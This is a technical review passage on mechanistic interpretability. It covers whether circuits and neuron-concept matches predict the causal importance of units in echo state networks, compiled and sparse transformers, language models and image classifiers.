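An echo state network is a recurrent network, which means that its neurons feed back into one another over time. Its hidden layer, called the reservoir, has random connections that never change. Training adjusts only the readout, a set of weights that combines the reservoir's activity into an output. At each time step t, the reservoir's activity x is

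x(t) = (1 − a) · x(t−1) + tanh(W_in · u(t) + W · x(t−1) + W_fb · y(t−1))

and the output is y(t) = W_out · x(t), leaving out an optional direct term from the input. Here u is the input, a sets how quickly old activity fades, W holds the connections within the reservoir, and W_fb feeds the output back in. Because W is known exactly and training doesn't alter it, researchers can compare it with the influence that nodes actually have.

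*Causal Influences Decouple From Their Underlying Network Structure In Echo State Networks* (Fakhar, Hadaeghi and Hilgetag, 2022) makes this comparison in a reservoir with a brain-inspired structure. It first estimates each node's contribution to the output by ablating nodes in combination. It then takes each node in turn as a target and applies the same method to the target's activity instead of the output. The resulting Shapley values measure how much each of the other nodes influences the target.

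In a well-tuned network, nodes influenced one another largely regardless of whether they were connected, but in a network with the same connections and poorly chosen parameters, influence depended on which nodes were connected. Fakhar and colleagues explain this by dividing influence into a direct part, which travels along a connection between two nodes, and an indirect part, which travels through other nodes. They suggest the indirect part may be crucial to good performance.

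A linear simplification shows how tuning could have this effect. Without the tanh and the fading, the total influence of nodes on one another over time is W + W² + W³ + …, where W covers direct connections and the higher powers cover longer routes. Activity along the reservoir's most persistent pattern is multiplied at each step by ρ, the spectral radius of W. For that pattern, direct connections contribute ρ and longer routes contribute ρ²/(1 − ρ), so the ratio of indirect to direct influence is ρ/(1 − ρ). This ratio is 0.11 at ρ = 0.1 and 1.9 at ρ = 0.66, the best setting in a later echo state network from the same group.

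The result counts against predicting importance from direct connections alone. It is less of a problem for a rule that adds up all paths, such as the influence score, which uses the same series. But a path sum is exact only in a linear network, and the tanh makes each node's effect depend on the activity of the others. A list of connections also isn't enough to predict influence, since the same wiring produced two different patterns of influence.

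### When activity misleads

*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a unit's activity reflects its contribution. The first test fed 30 sine waves into a single artificial neuron. When the neuron only added them up, each wave's Shapley value at every moment equaled the wave's own value. Applying a tanh to the sum distorted the contributions in ways that depended on the other waves.

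An example with two inputs shows why. If both are 1, the output is tanh(1 + 1) = 0.96 and each input has a Shapley value of 0.48, half the output. If the inputs are 1 and −1, the output is 0 and the positive input's Shapley value is 0.76, although its activity is the same as before.

They then trained an echo state network with 36 reservoir nodes to continue a chaotic sequence of numbers. Each node's Shapley value was a sequence, and the 36 sequences added up to the network's output. Node 32 was barely active, staying between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet it made a large contribution. The correlation between a node's activity and its contribution ranged from positive to negative across the network, even for nodes whose activity was very similar. A second network, trained to produce waves of a chosen frequency, showed the same mismatch between activity and contribution.

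The readout weights explained part of the difference. The activity of the node with the largest weight varied little, but its contribution varied a lot, while the node with the smallest weight showed the reverse. This pattern held across 50 random seeds. Multiplying a node's activity by its outgoing weight should therefore predict its contribution better than activity alone.

Even the product of a node's activity and its readout weight differs from the node's Shapley value. Both the products and the Shapley values sum exactly to the output, but they divide it among the nodes differently because ablating one node changes the activity of the others. A circuit could therefore account perfectly for how the intact network produces its output and still give the wrong importance scores.

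### What carries over to trained transformers

In echo state networks, predictions of influence can be poor even when the wiring is fully known, but this doesn't show how often the same happens in language models. Training never changes the connections inside an echo state network's reservoir, so it can't make the nodes there specialise, as it can in a transformer. Activity in a reservoir can also circulate indefinitely, whereas every path in a transformer's forward pass ends after a fixed number of layers. Every MLP neuron in a transformer writes to the residual stream, which gives it a direct route to the output. These differences suggest that indirect influence may be easier to trace in a transformer, though attention and normalisation add complications that a reservoir doesn't have.

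Neuroscientists face a similar problem with connectomes, which are maps of the connections in a brain. The review *Connectomes* distinguishes a map of which neurons can affect one another from a model of how strongly they do, and building that model requires perturbing neurons. It also reports that researchers simulated silencing or activating neurons in a whole-brain model based on a connectome, and that experiments on living flies supported the predictions. Wiring can therefore predict causal effects when it is combined with a working model of how neurons respond, which is known exactly for an artificial network.

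### Transformers built around known programs

Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a tool that compiles a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. For example, the program might calculate what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. Each step of the program corresponds to known parts of the transformer, so the correct circuit is known without any search. The two toy transformers on which Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC were built with Tracr.

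Unlike trained transformers, however, compiled ones have mostly zero weights and activations, and they never store several features in the same directions. A method that succeeds on them may rely on these properties. Lindner and colleagues intend them mainly as test cases for interpretability tools, and doubt that anyone will compile a full language model.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, used 85 compiled transformers as templates for more realistic ones. They assigned each step of a program to an attention head or MLP block in a new transformer, then trained that transformer to behave like the program even under intervention. Training combined three requirements:

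1. The new transformer must give the right answer on ordinary inputs.
2. If one step of the program takes its value from a different input, and the matching component of the transformer does the same, both must give the same output.
3. If a component with no assigned step takes its value from a different input, the output must not change.

The paper adds the third requirement to an existing training method. Without it, components outside the intended circuit could perform part of the computation. An 86th model uses a simplified version of the object-recipient circuit from GPT-2 small.

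Gupta and colleagues tested search methods on 16 of these models, measuring how well each method separated edges in the true circuit from the other edges. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no statistically significant difference between them. ACDC was clearly better than a method that learns which nodes to mask, whereas earlier tests on hand-found circuits had shown no clear difference. Plain EAP did poorly. Gupta and colleagues suggest this was because training had made the models' gradients very small, so the gradient at a single point could give an important component a low score. EAP-IG avoided this problem by averaging gradients.

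These tests measured only whether a method could tell which edges belong to the circuit. A method gets a perfect score if it scores every true edge higher than every false one, even if it ranks the true edges in the wrong order. The components were also whole heads and MLP blocks, so the tests don't measure which neurons within a block matter.

### Does a known circuit fix how much each part matters?

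The known circuits in these models establish which parts each model uses, but not how much each part matters. For every component, Gupta and colleagues measured how often the output changed when the component took its value from a different input. In 11 of the 17 models they tabulated, every component in the circuit scored 1.00, so these circuits can't test a predicted ranking of their components.

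In the other six models, including the one based on GPT-2 small, components of the same circuit had different effects. In one model, the scores ranged from 0.13 to 1.00. In another, at least one component of the true circuit scored 0.00 after rounding. Part of this variation comes from the inputs. A component that computes a yes-or-no value can change the output only when that value differs between the two inputs, so its score depends on how often the values differ.

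The objection holds for a circuit that is only a diagram, but a program contains more information because anyone can run it, replace one of its steps with the value from another input, and count how often the output changes. Gupta and colleagues trained their models until they matched the program on every such test in the validation data. The program should therefore predict which components matter and how large each one's effect is, at least for inputs like those in training.

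The training guarantees that success, so it isn't evidence that circuits found in ordinary models would predict effects equally well. It does show that predicting an effect from a circuit requires knowing how each part combines its inputs and which inputs the model will receive. The guarantee covers only one intervention at a time, so it doesn't extend to Shapley values. Three of the models show that it doesn't extend to other replacement values either. The table gives the share of inputs on which ablating one component changed the output, from the lowest-scoring component to the highest.

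| Program | In the circuit, value from another input | In the circuit, mean | In the circuit, zero | Outside the circuit, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71–0.99 | 0.61–0.76 | 0.82–0.98 | 0.00–1.00 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.10 |
| 21 | 0.13–1.00 | 0.11–0.31 | 0.00–0.82 | 0.00–0.11 |

In the model for program 20, zero ablation made the circuit look irrelevant and some components outside it look slightly important. Training may be partly responsible, because it penalised outside components only if their variation affected the output, so they could still supply a constant that later parts relied on. Setting such a component to zero removes the constant, while replacing it with its mean or its value on another input keeps it. Gupta and colleagues also say the intended circuits may not be entirely correct.

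They then measured the same effects in GPT-2 small itself, on 10,000 prompts for the object-recipient task. Some heads outside the published circuit had larger effects than some heads inside it. The first layer's MLP block had an effect of 0.999 but isn't in the circuit, because Wang and colleagues didn't study it. A mismatch between importance scores and a circuit found by hand can therefore mean that the circuit is incomplete.

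### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) came closer to the level of single neurons in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so its role is easier to trace. The nodes of their circuits are individual neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and single channels through which a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each edge between nodes is one nonzero weight.

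The circuits in these models, unlike those in compiled models, are not known in advance, so Gao and colleagues had to search for them. They used 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned an on-off switch for every node, balancing accuracy against the number of nodes left on, and froze the other nodes at their mean activation. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task.

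Choosing nodes by attribution score required far larger circuits to reach the same accuracy, possibly because attribution rates each node separately, while the switches are learned together. Learned switches can drop one of two redundant nodes, as ACDC does, but a ranking tends to keep both or neither. A smaller circuit therefore isn't necessarily a better guide to importance.

The circuit for closing strings is small enough to suggest a prediction about particular neurons. One neuron in the first MLP responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second. Fixing the first neuron at its mean stops the head from picking out the mark. The head may then average over the whole text, so a faint signal about the type of mark could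 survive. If the second neuron is fixed at its mean, this route carries no information about the type. The circuit therefore suggests that the second neuron matters at least as much as the first. The diagram has only 12 nodes, so computing exact Shapley values within it would take 4,096 measurements.

Gao and colleagues used a circuit to predict how a model would behave on new inputs. The model computes how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. They therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused an error, as predicted. Long lists caused the same failure in ordinary models of similar ability. These are predictions in the strong sense, but they concern the output of the whole model, not the importance of individual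 nodes.

Their analysis also includes cases where circuit membership doesn't match importance. The automatic search kept some nodes that had almost no effect, and the researchers removed them by hand. They also left a node that did have an effect out of the bracket circuit. Attention layers 2 and 3 both write the signal for nesting depth to the same channel. Setting layer 3's contribution to zero raised the model's loss on ordinary code by 0.004 per token, while replacing it with a rescaled copy of layer 2's raised the loss by only 0.0007. Since layer 3 seemed mostly redundant, they removed it from the circuit and strengthened layer 2's signal to compensate. This makes the circuit easier to read, but anyone using membership to predict importance would predict that the layer 3 node has none.

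Gao and colleagues chose mean ablation partly because swapping values between paired prompts can miss necessary parts of a circuit. In one task, the model must track whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping values between them never changes the name, and the part of the circuit that copies it looks unimportant. Mean ablation removes the name, which shows that this part matters. But mean ablation can miss nodes that are nearly constant. In the string circuit, the channel that makes the last token attend to a quotation mark hardly varies. Fixing it at a constant raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.000026 per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss more than five times as much.

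Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and many nodes in the more complex circuits still have several roles. To connect the two kinds of model, they trained a sparse model to match an ordinary model that had already been trained, along with maps, called bridges, that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. So a role identified in a sparse model can predict the direction of an effect in an ordinary one, although this sparse model had been trained to correspond to the ordinary one.

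A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), looks for explanations of single weights that don't depend on one task, because a weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each. Even a correct account of its importance in one circuit may therefore not hold in another. The paper finds such explanations for a large fraction of the weights in sparse models but not in ordinary ones.

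## Evidence from ablations in language models

Language models have far too many neurons for the thorough sampling that worked on a 19-neuron game player, but researchers can still ablate units one at a time and check whether a circuit predicted the effects. Ameisen and colleagues did this for transcoder features, in the closest existing test of whether a circuit predicts importance. The test is indirect because it used learned features instead of neurons and measured the effects of single ablations instead of Shapley values. Other experiments ablate whole circuits of neurons or compare circuits across prompts, so they provide weaker evidence about how individual neurons rank.

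### Predicting the effect of each ablation

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in turn on each of 20 prompts and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the feature. They then correlated these effects with three measures from the intact run: the feature's activation, the weight of its direct edge to the output, and its influence score, which counts every path to the output. Influence predicted the effects best, followed by direct edge weight and then activation. Predictors that use more of the graph did better, so the indirect paths appear to contain information about importance.

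The comparison didn't include an ordinary attribution score, which also covers every path to the output but doesn't require a graph. Influence beat two simple baselines, but it might be no better than the scores researchers would otherwise use.

The correlations used the logarithms of both the predictor and the effect, so a predictor can score well by getting the order of magnitude right. If the effects range from 0.000001 to 0.1, a predictor that is often wrong by a factor of three would still correlate strongly with them, but it could put the ten largest effects in almost any order if they are close together. KL divergence also has no sign, so this test could not detect when influence fails to distinguish a feature that opposes the right answer from one that supports it. A test based on the logit difference would count that as an error.

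The interventions were narrower than an ordinary ablation. For a chosen range of layers, the researchers computed what the MLPs would output without the feature, held the outputs at those values, and let only later layers change. They also kept the attention patterns from the original prompt. If a feature matters because it changes where a head attends, its influence in the graph and its measured effect would therefore both be small, and so would agree, but an ordinary ablation would show a larger effect.

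In a second test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature over three layers, starting with its own, and recorded how much the activation of every later feature changed relative to its normal value. The Spearman correlation between this change and the ablated feature's influence on the later one was 0.72, averaged over 20 prompts. In the examples they plotted, few pairs of features had a large influence but no effect, or a small influence but a large effect. The correlation includes direct effects, which were almost certain to agree with the graph, so it could be lower for indirect effects alone.

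Predictions also became less accurate further downstream. The researchers made the same change in the real model and in the replacement model that the graph describes, then compared the responses. One layer later, the cosine similarity between them was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The responses diverged further over later layers, much more in size than in direction. The researchers suspect that the errors in size come from the replacement model's frozen normalisation. Early neurons affect the output through more layers than late neurons do, so a graph probably predicts the importance of early neurons less accurately.

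Single ablations can also mislead because several features often have the same effect. Each feature can then get a low score even if the group as a whole matters a great deal. When Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", it completed the acronym with "DAG". Six features promoted a continuation starting with D, while only one promoted an A in second place. Reversing the sign of that feature barely changed the output, and a visible effect required five times the strength. The researchers usually treat groups of similar features as one unit and describe individual features as partial contributors.

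The importance of neurons may be harder to predict than that of cross-layer features. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying any information that later layers need. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from a separate transcoder for each layer contained a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. A cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in the first layer, because each of its features can write to every later layer at once. Neurons can't do that, so they would appear at every step of the chain. The test on cross-layer features therefore avoided long chains, one of the situations where influence and Shapley values differ most.

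### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, working with neurons themselves. They used four kinds of sentence, including simple ones such as "The parents" and longer ones such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each kind, they kept the k neurons with the highest attribution scores. RelP scores produced the nearly perfect circuits of about 200 neurons described earlier, while circuits chosen with integrated gradients needed more neurons to perform as well.

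This result supports the choice of neurons but not their order. Reversing the ranking of the 200 neurons would not change the circuit or either ratio. The curve of faithfulness against k is more informative. Each point gives the metric with the top k neurons intact, so the rise between two points is the marginal contribution of the neurons added between them. A steep start means that the top-ranked neurons account for much of the metric by themselves. But the curve gives marginal contributions for only one order, while a Shapley value averages them over all orders.

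Arora and colleagues also tested the connections between neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, they kept only the highest-scoring edges and ablated the rest. With their best edge scores, which counted only direct effects between neurons, the circuit needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness. Scores that also counted effects through intermediate neurons did worse. The evidence is therefore stronger for the list of neurons than for the connections between them. Attribution scores already supply such a list, so a circuit can improve on them only through its connections.

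In another experiment, the researchers traced how the chat-tuned version of the model answers the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They kept neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens, then removed 12 by hand, which left 257. They selected 23 of these with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six clusters. They then multiplied the activations in one cluster at a time by a factor between −4 and 4.

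| Cluster | Neurons | Did steering change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Yes |
| State | 6 | No |
| Dallas | 2 | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | Yes |

The changes fitted the labels. When the researchers suppressed the two "Texas" neurons, for example, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state. Suppressing the "state" cluster, however, didn't change the top answer, although the cluster had as many neurons as any other and they had all passed the same attribution threshold. The top answer is a coarse measure, so suppressing these neurons may still have lowered the score for Austin. But the "state" step wasn't critical to the answer, even though it appears in the diagram. And because the researchers chose the 23 neurons based on their descriptions, the experiment doesn't show how these neurons rank in importance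 against the other 234.

Arora and colleagues came closer to prediction in the strong sense with a neuron they had found while tracing one question. It had the highest attribution score of the "say a capital" neurons, and they rescaled it from zero to twice its normal activation on all 50 questions in their dataset. As mentioned earlier, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most examples, so the neuron also mattered on many questions they hadn't traced it on. But the test covered only one neuron, so it can't show whether attribution scores rank neurons correctly.

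### Different prompts, different neurons

A circuit can only predict which neurons matter for a task if the same neurons matter from one prompt to the next. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests this in five models with roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks: two-digit addition, logical expressions, the object-recipient task, a multiple-choice task about colours, and two sets of science exam questions. The procedure has four steps:

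1. Score every unit on each of 1,000 prompts, and keep the top 10% as that prompt's circuit.
2. Form the task's circuit from the units that appear in at least half of the prompt circuits.
3. Calculate reuse, the average share of a prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit.
4. Set the task's circuit to zero and measure the loss of accuracy on 200 new prompts.

The researchers ablated a task's circuit, first with heads and MLP blocks as the units and then with neurons, using both EAP-IG and RelP scores. They compared the resulting damage with the damage from ablating a random set of the same size and from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks.

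| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra loss compared with a random set, as a share of original accuracy | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Extra loss compared with other tasks' circuits, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The heads and MLP blocks that recur across prompts also recur across tasks. With EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit damaged performance on a task almost as much as ablating its own circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads directed 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which suggests a general-purpose role. A high importance score for a component this large may therefore reveal little about the behaviour under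 study, much like a high score for an early filter in Inception-v3.

Neurons show the reverse pattern. Ablating a task's own neuron circuit reduced accuracy by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's circuit when activations were set to zero, and by 36.1 points more when they were set to their mean. These circuits therefore identify neurons that matter for a particular task. But on a typical prompt, only about 4% of the high-scoring neurons belong to the recurring set.

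The 10% cut-off probably exaggerates this instability. In Gemma 2 2B, it selects about 24,000 neurons per prompt, many of which presumably have tiny scores and easily change rank. On the addition task, 851 neurons appeared in at least half of the circuits, so they could make up at most 4% of any one circuit. With a 1% cut-off, each circuit has about 2,400 neurons, and the 348 that appeared in at least half of the circuits could make up as much as 15% of one. So on this task the highest-ranked neurons vary less between prompts than the rest, but they still vary considerably.

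On the object-recipient task, ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. The researchers found a likely explanation by repeating the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the top 10% of features for each prompt lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, making that name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. If neurons behave the same way, a circuit limited to neurons that recur across prompts would leave out the ones that determine the answer.

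Features also performed much like neurons on the other measures. Average reuse in Gemma 2 2B was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. Feature circuits averaged 226 features, about a tenth of the 2,242 neurons in the average neuron circuit, but ablating them did similar damage. Features therefore vary from prompt to prompt as neurons do, and the features that Ameisen and colleagues used may vary too.

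### Different methods, different neurons

The choice of attribution method also affects which neurons appear to matter. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the scores that EAP-IG and RelP gave to heads and MLP blocks on the same prompt had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. It ranged from 0.39 to 0.61 in the two Llama models and from 0.13 to 0.42 in the Gemma models. The comparison used the absolute values of the RelP scores, so some of the disagreement may come from how it handled signs.

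Because the two methods' rankings correlate at only 0.36, they can't both have a correlation above 0.82 with any third ranking, including the true one. This limit holds whether the third ranking measures single-ablation effects or Shapley values, but each method could still be very accurate for a different kind of importance.

The researchers compared the neurons in the resulting circuits. The Jaccard overlap, which is the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either circuit, averaged 0.16. This is far above the overlap of about 0.004 expected for two random sets of 2,000 neurons in Gemma 2 2B. But at 0.16, two circuits of equal size share only about 28% of their neurons.

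Despite this difference, ablating either neuron circuit did nearly the same damage (see the table above). The shared neurons might be responsible for most of it, in which case the two methods mostly agree on which neurons matter and differ mainly on unimportant ones. Or the behaviour might require many neurons at once, so that removing any sufficiently large part of them would break it. In that case, each method's list leaves out some neurons that matter. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by ablating the shared neurons separately from those that only one method selected.

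### Results on a shared benchmark

Mueller and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to compare methods on the same models and tasks. It scores each method in two ways, both based on the faithfulness of its circuits over a range of sizes. The circuit performance ratio is higher when circuits retain more of the metric. The circuit-model distance is the average gap between faithfulness and 1, so lower is better. Because both scores cover many sizes, they test a ranking more thoroughly than a single circuit does.

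Brunello and colleagues, whose method scores complete paths, published some of the leaderboard in November 2025. The table gives the circuit-model distance.

| What the method scores | Object recipient, GPT-2 small | Object recipient, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Each edge, by patching it | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Each edge, by EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
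| Each node, by integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Complete paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

In Qwen-2.5, EAP-IG produced much better circuits than patching each edge and measuring the result. This is surprising, because EAP-IG only approximates that measurement. Redundancy could explain it. If two edges can replace each other, patching either one alone has little effect, so patching edges one at a time misses both. EAP-IG takes its gradients on blends of the original and corrupted prompts, where the second edge may no longer fully replace the first. The leaderboard doesn't test this explanation, but the result is a reason not to treat single-ablation effects as the standard that every other score should match.

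The two benchmark scores also depend differently on negative components, which work against the right answer. Patching each edge in GPT-2 small gives a performance ratio of 2.30 and a distance of 0.02. One series of circuits can't achieve both, since an average faithfulness of 2.30 is far from 1. The high ratio presumably comes from circuits that leave out negative edges, and the small distance from circuits that keep them. A method's place on the leaderboard therefore depends partly on whether harmful components count as important.

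Arora and colleagues report that RelP is the best-performing attribution method on MIB. But the circuits in these comparisons consist of attention heads and MLP blocks, so a method could rank 26 MLP blocks correctly and still rank the thousands of neurons inside each one badly.

### One ranking for a whole task

Even if the important neurons change from prompt to prompt, a task still has a single ranking for a circuit to predict, at least for Shapley values. Shapley values are linear in the metric, so a neuron's value for the average logit difference over many prompts is the average of its values on the individual prompts.

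That average may not describe any single prompt well. Suppose 20 neurons each contribute 10 on a different one of 20 prompts and nothing on the rest, while another neuron contributes 0.6 on every prompt. The 20 neurons average 0.5 each, so the other neuron ranks first for the task even though it never ranks first on any prompt. A circuit traced on one prompt would correctly rank that prompt's active neuron first, but would seem to fail when compared with the task's ranking. A fair comparison either uses the same prompt for the circuit and the importance scores or averages the circuit's predictions over all the prompts used for the scores.

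Averages over many prompts also change less from sample to sample than results for individual prompts do. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* includes a neuron in a task's circuit if it appears in at least half of 1,000 prompt circuits. If a neuron's true rate of appearance is 50%, the standard error of the observed rate is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with about 11 points for 20 prompts. Another 1,000 prompts of the same kind would therefore add or remove only neurons with rates close to 50%. So the task's circuit could be highly reproducible even though it covers only 4% of a typical prompt's circuit.

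This calculation covers only variation in the prompts. The search can add more variation, as in the repeated ACDC runs described earlier, which gave different but interchangeable circuits for the same condition. The calculation also assumes that the new prompts resemble the old ones, and Rai and colleagues' transfer tests show that faithfulness can fall quickly when the task changes slightly.

In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found a core of components that recurs across passages of ordinary text. They tested ten models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,000 short Wikipedia passages. For each passage, they worked backwards from the prediction, repeatedly adding the available edge that made up the largest share of its target's input. About a thousandth of the edges was enough to recover the model's most likely next token, and a hundredth recovered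 40% to 60% of the total probability. When they selected a thousandth of the edges in Qwen3-14B, the most frequent fifth of components accounted for 80% of the edges selected across the dataset.

This stability resembles what the six-task study found for heads and MLP blocks, and it has similar limits. Kervadec and colleagues also counted residual connections as components, and almost any prediction needs some of those. They chose edges by the size of what each carries rather than by the effect of removing it. A recurring MLP block could still rely on different neurons each time.

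Further training can change a circuit as well. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tracks heads and MLP blocks through the training of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Early in training, 44% to 67% of the components in a prompt's circuit, depending on the task, appeared in the circuits for at least 95% of the prompts. For most of the rest of the main training run, that share was between 0% and 26%. The final stage, which used a smaller amount of curated data, changed the object-recipient circuit in particular. Ablating a large version of that circuit removed more of the model's accuracy than ablating a random set of the same size. The difference was 50% to 70% before the final stage and only 9% to 13% after it.

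## Whether neurons that match a concept are the ones that matter

You often can't infer what a neuron is for from what activates it. A neuron that responds to every plural noun, for example, may play no part in subject-verb agreement. The "state" neurons in the question about Dallas had clear labels, yet suppressing them didn't change the model's top answer. A proper test measures both how well a neuron matches a concept and how much damage ablating that same neuron does.

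### Scoring the match

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, scores the filters of image networks. It uses pictures in which people have outlined objects, parts and other visual concepts. For each filter, it marks the pixels where the filter is strongly active and compares them with the outlines of each concept, using the intersection over union:

IoU = (pixels in both masks) / (pixels in either mask)

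Suppose a filter is active on 40 pixels, beds cover 50, and 30 pixels are in both. Then 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 pixels are in at least one mask, and the IoU is 30/60 = 0.5. The filter's label is the concept with the highest IoU.

Compositional explanations also allow logical combinations of concepts. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) searches formulas of up to three concepts joined by AND, OR and AND NOT. It uses a segmentation model to outline the concepts, so users can test any concept they can name. In the example, suppose sofas cover another 12 pixels and the filter is active on 8 of them. "Bed OR sofa" then covers 62 pixels, of which 38 are active, and the IoU rises to 38/64 = 0.59. Some of any such improvement comes from having more formulas to try.

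IoU also tends to be higher when the regions being compared are larger. If a filter and a concept each cover a random half of all pixels, their expected IoU is about 0.33, but if each covers a random 5%, it is only 0.03. La Rosa and Gilpin divided each filter's activations into five ranges and explained each range separately. For 512 filters in a network that recognises places, the average IoU with outlines drawn by people fell from 0.219 in the lowest range to 0.070 in the highest. The lowest range may score higher just because it covers more of each picture, so weak activations don't necessarily match concepts best.

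When there are no pixels to compare, researchers can use mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about whether a concept is present. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) calls the normalised version a neuron's saliency for that concept. The neuron's selectivity for the concept is that saliency divided by the sum of its saliencies for all the concepts tested. A neuron with a saliency of 0.2 for one concept and 0.05 for each of four others has a selectivity of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 for the first. If researchers test twelve more concepts and the neuron has a saliency of 0.05 for each, that selectivity drops to 0.2, although the neuron hasn't changed.

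Knauer and colleagues applied both measures to TabPFN, a model for tabular data, using emergency-department records as inputs and diagnoses as concepts. Fewer than 1% of the units were significantly salient and selective. They also used a version of Shapley values to train small classifiers that read a diagnosis from a few units, and these classifiers missed the most selective pairs of unit and diagnosis. The Shapley values describe the added classifiers, not TabPFN's predictions, and the study didn't ablate any units, but the results suggest that selective units and useful units can differ even when the task is only to read out the concept.

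### The dispute over class selectivity

The best-known test of the inference used image classes instead of concepts. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, defined a neuron's class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its mean activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its mean on all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on zebras and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. They then set neurons or filters to zero one at a time and measured the change in the network's loss on test images.

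In a classifier of handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was 0.095. In a network for small photographs it was −0.428, so more selective filters tended to matter less. Part of that negative correlation could come from analyzing all layers together, since selectivity rises with depth while ablations do more damage in early layers. But when Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately, the early layers still showed a negative relationship and the later ones showed none. They found similar results when they used mutual information instead of selectivity. They concluded that studying highly selective neurons may be misleading, though they noted that they had not tested selectivity for features smaller than a class.

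Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance is the wrong measure of a filter's importance. One filter in their network, which classifies 365 kinds of place, responds to beds. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy averages over all classes, so those two losses together lower it by about 0.1 points. For more than half of the filters in the last convolutional layer, ablating the filter lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

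The worst loss among 365 classes will look large partly by chance. To test whether chance explained the result, Zhou and colleagues ablated random directions, each a mixture of many filters, and found smaller worst losses than when they ablated single filters. The specialisation is therefore real, and it is consistent with the class-specific filters that Ghorbani and Zou later found with Shapley values.

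Zhou and colleagues also compared concept IoU with ablation damage for the same filters. Removing filters that matched a concept better did less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to the worst-hit class. Concept IoU was less strongly related to worst-class damage than class selectivity was, perhaps because a concept such as "bed" is useful for several classes. Even the link with class selectivity wasn't strong. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude between selectivity and worst-class damage, and notes that many highly selective filters were unimportant.

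A filter's concepts predicted which class its ablation would damage most much better than they predicted how large the damage would be. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the filters of three networks, then used it to name the most damaged class for each filter in two other networks. Given each filter's IoU with 1,198 concepts, the classifier was right 38.67% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for uniform guessing among 365 classes. Class selectivity did almost as well, at 38.08%. These were predictions in the strong sense, because the rule was fixed before anyone ablated the test filters.

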